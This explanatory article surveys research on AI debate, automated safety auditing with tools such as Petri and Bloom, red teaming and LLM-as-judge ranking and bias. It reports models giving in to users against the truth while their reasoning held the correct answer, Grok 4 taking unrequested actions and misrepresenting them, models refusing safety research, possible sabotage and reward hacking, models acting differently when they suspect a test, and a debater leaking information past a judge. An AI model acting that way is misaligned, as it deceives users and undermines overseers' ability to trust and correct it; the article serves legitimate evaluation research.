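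### Whether the truth is easier to defend

The case for debate rests on a premise stated by Irving, Christiano and Amodei: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A false claim has to fail somewhere, and the opponent needs to find only one failure. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule that someone claims has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one, an organiser who checks a single requirement at random has a 1/100 chance of finding the conflict. An opponent who knows where the conflict is can name it, so the organiser needs to check only that requirement.

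Critics of the premise reply that the opponent may not know either. A dishonest debater can build what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which has an error somewhere in its many steps, so that the honest debater is sure the conclusion is wrong but can't say which step fails. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains that the opponent then has to guess. None of the experiments above tests this properly, because three rounds of 100 or 150 words leave little room for such an argument.

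The premise may also hold for only some questions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a system of equations with choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy, where a compelling lie might beat the correct answer.

The direct evidence mostly supports the premise. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer in the studies by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues. This advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive in debates about a story hidden from the judge, but it showed no clear trend on questions where nothing was hidden.

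Part of the advantage may come from how developers train chat assistants. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when defending a wrong answer, so the researchers had to select which wrong answers to use and adjust the prompts to reduce this. A model trained to deceive might not concede. Verified quotations also favoured the truth, since without them a debater could have invented a different story that the judge could not disprove.

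Carro and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection. Defending a false answer is a lie only if the debater believes it is false, and a model that is sincerely mistaken might argue as well as one that is right. They recorded four models' stances on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, then had the models debate. Models won more often when they defended their own stance, which supports the premise if a stable stance counts as a belief. But a second judge, comparing arguments from the same model, rated those against the model's own stance higher in quality, especially in clarity and relevance.

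Their 2026 study found a less encouraging result when the judges were copies of the same model. The researchers told copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start with true or false beliefs and had them discuss, in groups of three, a debate they had all read. Copies outnumbered on the correct side gave in 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for those outnumbered on the wrong side. In groups of different models, the wrong side gave in more often. Because the copies had been told what to believe, the result may reflect how firmly they followed those instructions rather than how persuasive the falsehoods were.

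Prompted debates also can't show what happens when models are trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), training with a critic kept a weaker judge reliable for longer than training on the judge's verdict alone, but only after the researchers limited the length of the criticism.

Even if the truth always won, a debater could still influence the judge's views on other matters. A debater defending a true claim about a drug, for example, could choose which true facts to mention so as to turn the judge against the manufacturer. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse a mathematical version in which a debater has to report a series of probabilities, each accurate to within a tolerance. By shifting every report slightly in one direction, the debater can pass on information about an unrelated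 question and still win. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The researchers propose checking for discrepancies across several rounds at once, which limits these shifts but gives the judge more work.

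## Having one model test another for harmful behaviour

A safety test examines how one model, the target, behaves. A second model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays every part except the target's, including the user and often the software that the target operates. A judge then scores the transcript for a particular behaviour, such as lying to the user. Developers can run thousands of these conversations before they release a model, far more than people could write and read.

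### A user who won't accept the right answer

A harmless example is a test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave models 100 questions that each contain a false assumption. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who firmly believes the assumption and is puzzled that the model being tested disagrees.

After each reply, the judge scored how firmly the target still held the correct position, from 4 down to 0. A score of 0 meant that the target had stated the false claim as its own view, without qualification. The simulated user kept writing one-sentence objections, without seeing the scores or the target's reasoning, until the target scored 0 or the conversation reached 25 turns.

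One question assumed that traffic lights detect waiting cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically. It still disagreed with the user on turn 9 but agreed on turn 12. In its reasoning for turn 12, it called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but left it out of the reply.

| Target | No correct answer on turn 1 | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 |
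|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |

(The last two columns include the cases in the first.)

An earlier benchmark, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), stops after five turns, which would have missed more than half of GPT-5.6 Terra's failures. Lack of knowledge explains few of the failures. For every model whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct answer in at least half of the failures.

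A person labelled 100 of the replies, half of which the judge had marked as collapses, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The two agreed on 88% (kappa 0.76). If all 12 disagreements were collapses that the person rejected, about a quarter of the collapses the judge marked in the sample were false alarms. A longer conversation gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm, so its errors may account for some of the rise between turns 5 and 25. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, and the researchers warn that this may have biased its own result.

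### From single questions to simulated workplaces

Red teaming, the search for a system's failures, is slow by hand. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 attempts written by people. Earlier that year, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Perez, Huang and colleagues, used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, to generate 500,000 questions. A second instance of Gopher, prompted to act as a chatbot, answered them. A smaller model that the researchers had trained to detect offensive text flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%.

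They then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writer for drawing offensive answers. The rate of such answers rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word. This method repeatedly exploited one weakness, so it tested the chatbot less broadly than the first. The chatbot was the same in both experiments, so neither rate measures how often an ordinary user would get an offensive answer.

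Most of these tests ended after one answer, but newer auditors adapt to what the target does. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that works this way. A researcher provides a "seed", which describes the situation and behaviour to test. The auditor then plans the conversation, writes the target's standing instructions and sends messages as the user. If the target opens an email inbox, the auditor makes up the emails. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and continue from there in a different way.

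Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. On a scale of overall misaligned behaviour from 0 to 1, where lower is better, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored about 0.15. GPT-4o was among the four worst, at 0.42 to 0.44. The transcripts also showed that models working inside fictional companies sometimes tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders, even when the act was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that they were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

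In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), each of two auditor models ran 181 seeds on every target, and three judge models scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when the user asked.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It later handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company would control it. This independence matters because Petri's published comparisons put Anthropic's own models at or near the top.

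Petri is meant for discovering behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) built a second tool, *Bloom*, to measure how often a known behaviour occurs. A researcher describes one behaviour, and models write many scenarios that might bring it out, play them through without going back, and score the results. The team tested 16 models for four behaviours, such as encouraging a user's delusions, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. They counted a conversation as a failure if it scored at least 7 out of 10.

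The team also scored 40 transcripts by hand. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.1, gave scores that had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that both put the transcripts in the same order. Other judges did worse, partly because the team had refined the judge's prompt in response to mistakes made by Claude models.

### Two laboratories test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, after switching off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

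According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini about as well behaved as its own models but was concerned that people could misuse GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It found some sycophancy in every model except o3.

In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were good at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but worse than OpenAI's own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at resisting attempts to get round their safety training. On questions designed to test whether models make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more. Which behaviour is safer depends on how much harm a refusal does compared with a wrong answer.

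Neither company claimed that its tests ranked the models fairly. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude the exact prompts that people had already used successfully against OpenAI's models, so the test couldn't reveal weaknesses that only Claude has. In another test, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for the automatic grader's errors.

Fixed prompts at least give every model the same test. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 500 prompts about risks to children, and a panel of three judges found between 2% and 58% of each model's replies unacceptable. Two parents who rated a sample of the replies agreed on only 78% of them (kappa 0.525), so some of these verdicts would be disputable whoever gave them.

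### How common the behaviour is

An audit can show that the target is able to lie, but how often it lies in the audit depends heavily on the seeds. If 20 of 100 seeds give the target a reason to lie, and it lies in half of those, its rate is 10%. With 40 such seeds, the same model's rate would be 20%. Anthropic therefore advises using Petri's scores to compare models rather than reading them as absolute rates.

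The auditor's knowledge can matter just as much. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) paired two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, with two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. One behaviour they measured was reward hacking, here meaning cheating on a coding task that had no honest solution. They usually ran 20 audits per condition and scored each from 1 to 10.

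When the auditor could read transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark, reward-hacking scores rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase also appeared when the auditor saw only the abstract of the paper describing the benchmark, so the transcripts themselves added little. The increase probably came from the auditor having a clearer idea of what to look for.

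Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration had the opposite effect, lowering average scores from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs had almost no reward hacking to begin with. The codebase may have kept the auditor from inventing more tempting situations. That would be a drawback when searching for possible failures but could help when estimating how a model behaves on ordinary code.

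### When an audit finds nothing

When an audit finds no harmful behaviour, the target may be safe or the auditor may be too weak to expose the problem. When Tang and colleagues replaced their simulated user with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek's collapse rate fell from 92% to 75%. A fixed script found failures on 20% of questions by turn 5, compared with 50% for the full method.

Technical failures can also look like good behaviour. In one of Slater and colleagues' audits, the auditor wrote its commands as ordinary text, so the software never ran them. The judge had no audit to read, and the target got the lowest, and therefore best, possible score. OpenAI's service also refused many of the requests GPT-5.6 Sol made as an auditor, and the researchers had to leave its audits out of one of their three analyses.

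Testing an auditor on models with known faults gives a better idea of what the auditor can find. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd habits, hid the instructions from the auditor and judge, and compared the results with those from the same models without the instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for nine habits but not for self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as much. The choice of auditor also mattered. For the habit of growing steadily more peppy, the two versions differed by only about one point with GPT-5 as auditor, compared with about six with the other auditors.

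Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), who work at or with the British government's AI Security Institute, had no such check in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They looked for sabotage by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each target worked as a research assistant in an AI company and had opportunities to do safety research badly on purpose. The judge flagged some transcripts, but all the flagged ones that people reviewed were false alarms. The researchers confirmed no sabotage, though Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help.

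The researchers had difficulty tuning the judge to recognise sabotage because they had no real examples of it, and reviewing flagged transcripts can't uncover sabotage that the judge missed. They also point out that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will notice. Rare behaviour is hard to find even with a perfect auditor and judge. A target that misbehaves in 1% of conversations has about a 5% chance of not misbehaving in any of 300.

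### Targets that recognise the test

Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of Souly and colleagues' scenarios without reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the early Opus 4.5. When a target says it suspects a test, a Petri auditor may go back and try another approach, so the suspicion may not appear in the final version of the conversation. Souly and colleagues therefore count these remarks in the final version, in any version and on average across versions.

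*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) explains that a target model's recognition that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. A target that thinks a website is simulated may do things to it that it wouldn't do to a real one, which makes the model look worse than it is. It may also behave better than usual if it recognises that its conduct is being tested. Most of the models in these audits considered, in the majority of runs, whether services such as GitHub were simulated. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such evaluations.

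Some clues that a scenario is a test come from flaws in the simulation, such as a tool that returns implausible results. Souly and colleagues reduced these flaws by closely imitating Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On everyday tasks, the best model could tell their simulation from real sessions only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sabotage scenarios were still easier for the models to recognise as tests. An unusual opportunity to do harm is itself a clue, and testers cannot remove it without removing what they want to test.

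Anthropic rewrote Petri's seeds and had another model reject unrealistic messages before they reached the target. Together, these changes reduced spoken suspicion in Claude models by a median of 47%. But some targets also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because they missed opportunities that were too well hidden in the more realistic scenarios. Anthropic has no firm evidence on how much suspicion targets leave unspoken.

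Comparing transcripts side by side catches some of the cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) had the auditor revise every message several times in response to criticism. Sonnet 4.6 then mistook the audit for the real conversation in 26% of pairs, up from 10%. Random guessing would give 50%.

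Another approach is to have the auditor continue a real session, so that the beginning of the conversation contains no invented details. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) does this with public coding sessions, and reports that Anthropic did something similar with internal sessions when testing its Mythos 5 model. Ordinary coding sessions rarely lead to the high-stakes situations that many safety tests are about, so this method is better suited to everyday faults, such as an agent doing more than the user asked.

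## Turning results into a ranking

To find the best of twenty models, a developer has to combine thousands of verdicts into one ranking. The order can depend on which models the judge compares and how researchers convert wins into scores.

### One baseline or every pair

The schedule that needs fewer comparisons matches every model against the same opponent, called the baseline. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, first used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as its baseline. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. A model's score is its win rate, the share of instructions on which the judge prefers its answer to the baseline's. Identical answers count as half a win.

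*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) built Arena-Hard in a similar way from 500 difficult prompts that visitors had sent to Chatbot Arena. The baseline is the March 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo writes its own solution to each prompt, then compares the model's answer with the baseline's on a five-point scale from a clear win to a clear loss. It judges each pair of answers in both orders, so each model gets 1,000 verdicts, for about $20.

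The alternative to a single baseline is a round robin, in which every model is compared with every other. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried both with 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0. A single baseline requires 21 × 750 = 15,750 verdicts from each judge, while a round robin has 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 pairs and requires 173,250.

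### From wins to ratings

Many leaderboards convert wins into ratings with a formula from the Elo system, which chess players use:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

P is the probability that model i beats model j, and Ri and Rj are their ratings. Only the difference between ratings matters, so researchers can set one model's rating to any convenient number, such as 1000. Models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated model. In June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) gave GPT-4 a rating of 1227 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 1130, based on 42,000 human votes across all the models. By the formula, GPT-4 should win 64% of its comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

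In chess, both players' ratings change after every game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. That makes sense for people, who improve or decline, but not for a language model that stays the same. Chatbot Arena therefore adopted the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It uses the same formula but finds the ratings that make all the recorded results most probable. Many researchers still call these Elo ratings.

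Ratings also predict results for pairs of models that have never been compared. If A beats B 60% of the time, its odds against B are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If B has the same odds against C, the formula gives A odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 against C, or a 69% chance of winning.

### How much chance can move a rating

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B. Solving the formula for the difference in ratings gives A a lead of

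400 × log₁₀(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 70 points.

If p is the win rate and n the number of independent comparisons, the 95% interval for the win rate is about

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.60 ± 0.096,

or roughly 50% to 70%. A's lead could therefore be close to zero or about 140 points. With 600 wins in 1,000 comparisons, the interval for the lead narrows to between 49 and 93 points. Arena-Hard's 1,000 verdicts per model would give a wider interval than this, because each prompt supplies two of them and they are not independent.

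Leaderboards often list models in an order that such intervals can't support. On Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, the models in third, fourth and fifth place score 0.716, 0.715 and 0.714. The difference between third and fifth place is equivalent to one prompt in 500. If every prompt were a plain win or loss, chance could move each score by about 0.04 in either direction. The five-point scale reduces this somewhat, but not nearly enough to rank the three models.

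### What a baseline can hide

A very strong baseline wastes many of the comparisons. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 22 models in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts. With o3 as the baseline, those prompts provide little information about which of the losing models is better. A very weak baseline causes the same problem because nearly every model beats it.

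The researchers used each of the 22 models as the baseline in turn and compared the resulting rankings with the one from the round robin. With DeepSeek V3 as judge, the ranking based on o3 had the lowest correlation with the round robin, 0.818, and put 21 of the 231 pairs of models in a different order. The ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, had the highest correlation, 0.957, and put five pairs in a different order.

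They also calculated how many prompts it takes to separate two similar models. A prompt helps only if the judge gives the two models different verdicts against the baseline. If one model does better on 55% of those prompts, researchers need 617 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But only 45% of comparisons were informative with o3 as the baseline, and 61% with o3-mini, the best baseline by this measure. The benchmark would therefore need 1,372 prompts with o3 or 1,012 with o3-mini, both more than Arena-Hard 2.0 has.

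*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) gave little weight to its AlpacaEval 2.0 results because its models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were too close together.

A baseline also becomes less useful as models improve. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 4 31B judge eight small open models. Qwen3.5-9B scored 81% against the March 2023 GPT-4 on the first version of Arena-Hard, but 50% on version 2.0, which uses o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash as baselines. Four weaker models scored between 7% and 24% on the first version, but only between 1% and 4% on version 2.0. The newer baselines suit strong models better but make weak ones almost impossible to tell apart, although the two versions also use different prompts, which may have contributed.

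Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair when there are three models, which takes no more verdicts than comparing each with an outside baseline. For a longer leaderboard, they recommend running a short trial first and using a mid-strength model as the baseline. In their tests, ten prompts were enough to show that the strongest and weakest models made poor baselines.

### When preferences go in a circle

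Ranking models through a baseline assumes that preferences are transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A judge can violate this. It might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for detail. If each of these wins happens 60% of the time, the choice of baseline determines which model comes first:

| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
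| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C, A, B |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

(Each baseline gets 50% against itself.)

A round robin removes the dependence on one baseline. Bradley-Terry would give all three models the same rating, since each wins half of its comparisons. It would therefore predict 50% for every pair, which is wrong for all three pairs, because one number per model can't represent models that beat each other in a circle.

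Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such circles in verdicts on AlpacaEval's instructions. They also counted inconsistent ties, for example when A ties with B and B with C, but A beats C. GPT-4 Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three models being compared were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo was inconsistent on 21 to 23% in both cases. Most of these inconsistencies involved near-ties. When the researchers treated even the slightest preference as a win, GPT-4 Turbo's rates fell to 0.25% and 2.9%.

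They then had GPT-4 Turbo compare every pair among 20 models, in both orders and twice per order. The overall win rates contained no circles, but one appeared when Xu and colleagues used a single verdict per comparison, in a random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Rankings still changed with the baseline. GPT-4o had a higher win rate than GPT-4 Turbo (68% to 67%) when the baseline was Llama 3 70B, but a lower one (68% to 72%) when it was Claude 3 Opus. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank with all 20 baselines. Intransitive preferences probably explain only some of these changes. With 805 instructions, chance can move each win rate by about three points, which is enough to reorder closely matched models even if the judge is perfectly consistent.

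Xu and colleagues propose a round robin scored with Bradley-Terry. Its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 86.3% with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, compared with 82.1% for AlpacaEval's fixed baseline. Of the 190 possible pairs of the 20 models, the round robin ordered 13 differently from the human ranking, and the baseline ordered 17 differently. Both results include the correction for answer length from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which made a bigger difference than switching from the baseline to a round robin. Without the correction, the round robin ordered 30 pairs differently and the baseline 35.

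To save money, they also designed a tournament that matches a new model against only a few opponents whose ratings are close to its current one. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes about five match-ups instead of 20, and the final rankings agreed with the human ranking almost exactly as well as those from the full round robin did.

More recent judges can still contradict themselves. *LFQA-HP-1M*, a 2026 study of long answers to questions, found circular verdicts in 4.7% of its tests of GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Random guessing would produce them 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of three verdicts are circular.

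Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare summaries of news articles for coherence. Circles appeared in 0.8 to 4.1% of triples, but between a third and a half of the articles had at least one. Each article had eight summaries, which form 56 triples, so even a rate of 0.8%, spread evenly, would affect 36% of articles. Reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove the circles brought one judge's ranking closer to the human one and moved another's further away, so it can't replace better verdicts.

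### Auto-Arena

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Arena*, had models do every job in the ranking process:

1. An examiner model writes questions in eight categories, such as coding and roleplay.
2. Two models debate each question in three rounds. In the first, A answers, B criticises the answer and asks a follow-up question, and A replies. They swap roles in the second round, and in the third each criticises and questions the other.
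3. Five judges read the debate and give separate verdicts. They then read one another's verdicts, reconsider and vote.

The judges are the five highest-ranked models at the time, excluding the debaters and other models from their families. Each pair of models debates 40 questions, and each model meets only a few opponents of similar rank.

In one debate, Yi-34B miscounted the ways to arrange the letters of "LETTER" (there are 180). Claude 3 Haiku pointed out the mistake and asked about "BANANA". Yi-34B got that wrong too, which showed that the first error was more than a slip.

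Zhao and colleagues compared their ranking with Chatbot Arena's using the Spearman correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For nine models, the correlation was 91.67%. It fell to 86.67% when the judges saw only the first answers, and to 88.33% when they voted without discussion. These differences are small. With nine models, swapping two neighbours changes ρ by 1.67 points, so the whole benefit of the debates is worth three such swaps.

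Discussion also raised the rate of agreement between two judges from 53% to 64%. Judges who read each other's opinions may just copy them, so higher agreement alone doesn't show that their verdicts improved.

When the researchers extended the list to 15 models, Auto-Arena's correlation with human rankings was 92.14%, while Arena-Hard's dropped from 85.71% to 45.36%. The 85.71% figure may cover fewer than nine models, because nine untied models can't produce that Spearman correlation. Li and colleagues had reported 93.2% for Arena-Hard on a different set of 20 models. A benchmark's correlation therefore depends heavily on which models are compared.

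### Why a high correlation says little about close models

Imagine 20 models in ten pairs, with a large gap in quality between pairs and a small one within each. A leaderboard puts the ten pairs in the right order but gets the order within every pair wrong. Each model is one place away from its true rank, so Σd² = 20 and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 20) / (20 × 399) ≈ 0.985.

The leaderboard has a 98.5% correlation with the true ranking but gets every close comparison wrong. Most of the correlation comes from easy comparisons, such as GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 70B.

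Li and colleagues therefore also measured separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% intervals don't overlap:

| Benchmark | Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 89.9% | 22.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 93.2% | 87.4% |

The correlations differ by only three points, but MT-Bench could confidently separate fewer than a quarter of the pairs.

Correlations also tend to be lower when all the models are strong. Lushtaku and colleagues tested judges on 20 recent models from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, using 100 prompts. For judges not specially trained for the task, correlations with the human ranking ranged from 0.67 to 0.78. The intervals were very wide, and Gemma 4 31B's correlation of 0.72 had one from 0.36 to 0.91. When the researchers used Gemma's verdicts to estimate the models' Elo ratings, the average error was 54 points. A model with a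 real lead of that size would win 58% of comparisons, so errors this large can easily reverse the order of two similar models.

A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot should therefore compare them directly, on enough prompts to detect the smallest difference that would matter. Detecting a 55% win rate again takes about 617 prompts on which the judge picks a winner. Even then, the result shows only which version the judge prefers. AlpacaEval's developers warn against replacing human evaluation with their benchmark for decisions such as whether to release a model.

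## Checking whether order, length and style sway the judge

A chatbot can rise in a ranking because the judge favours long answers or tends to pick whichever answer comes first. To test for this, researchers change one feature that should not matter, keep everything else the same, and count how many verdicts change. Swapping the two answers tests for position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Padding an answer with words that add nothing tests for verbosity bias, a tendency to favour longer answers that are no better. Adding headings and bullet points tests for style bias, a preference for one kind of formatting.

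A judge may also change its verdict when it reads the same prompt twice, so the test needs a control that repeats the prompt unchanged. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), three commercial models answered multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. For two of them, reordering the options changed the answers about as often as asking again in the same order.

### The 2023 tests

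Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 twice on each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions to get pairs of very similar answers, then had three judges compare each pair in both orders. To test whether padding swayed the judges, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

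| Judge | Consistent after swap | Favoured first answer | Favoured second answer | Fooled by padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 91.3% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% |

(In the remaining swap cases, the judge didn't give its verdict in the required format.)

GPT-4 rated whichever answer came first as more detailed when it compared one pair of answers about business etiquette in Japan. Much of Claude-v1's preference for the first answer was a preference for the label "Assistant A". When the researchers changed the assistants' labels in the prompt, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in only 11% of cases.

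The swap test was deliberately hard, since people might not be able to tell some of these answers apart either. GPT-4 was consistent on 86% of the mathematics and coding questions but only 36% of the humanities questions. When it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent 98.8% of the time. Position bias therefore matters most in close comparisons, which also determine how similar models rank.

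### Order in newer judges

Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between the first answer's share of wins and one half. They also measured test-retest reliability, which is how well a judge agrees with itself, beyond chance, when it repeats the same comparisons. These are four of their judges on MT-Bench:

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Verdicts changed by swap | Position bias |
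|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 |

Qwen and MiniMax change their verdicts about equally often after a swap, but probably for different reasons. Qwen almost never changes its mind on a repeat, so the order must be responsible. MiniMax is less steady even when nothing changes, and its changes after a swap favour neither position much. (Without ties, changing 18.9% of verdicts could give the first answer at most 59.5% of the wins, a bias of 0.095. Qwen's 0.192 must therefore owe something to ties or to a different calculation.)

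The best new judges are steadier than GPT-4 was, although this test used ordinary MT-Bench pairs rather than near-identical ones. The average judge changed 9.9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench.

The order of answers still mattered in Soumik's (2026) *Judging the Judges*, although the paper concluded that position bias is now negligible. On 400 real pairs from MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 12 ties when it saw each pair once. The number rose to 54 when Soumik also counted contradictory verdicts from the two orders as ties, so swapping the answers must have changed about 42 verdicts or more. Soumik based the conclusion on a separate test with pairs of identical answers, where position bias never exceeded 0.04 in any of five judges. Zheng and colleagues' judges had also called a tie every time on identical answers, so Claude-v1 would have passed that test too.

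The favoured position can depend on the layout of the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders in 24% to 53% of pairs, whereas tossing a coin would give 50%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom usually moved the bias from the first summary to the second.

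Low position bias on one task doesn't carry over to another either. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench, but when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it picked whichever came second in both orders in 794 of the 908 cases where order affected its verdict. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest position effects in *Tampered ML* (2026), where models compared a research design with a copy containing a planted flaw. When Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it could evidently find the flaw, but whether it did depended on the order.

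### Why studies disagree about length

Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and found less than 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik had judges compare short answers with longer versions that were supposed to add no new facts, and subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. Both studies included the same five models:

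| Judge | Correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for longer answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Since the models are the same, the difference probably comes from the tests. With 50 pairs, chance can move Soumik's scores by as much as 0.28 in either direction. The preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be explained by chance, but Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may not be.

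The answers in Norman and colleagues' test differed in quality as well as length, and quality may have decided most verdicts, but a correlation so close to zero is still surprising. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that a program using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, could predict 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. Judges that agree with those votes more than 80% of the time should show some of the same pattern. One possible explanation is that the calculation took length differences in the order of presentation but recorded verdicts by model, which would make the results from the two orders cancel out.

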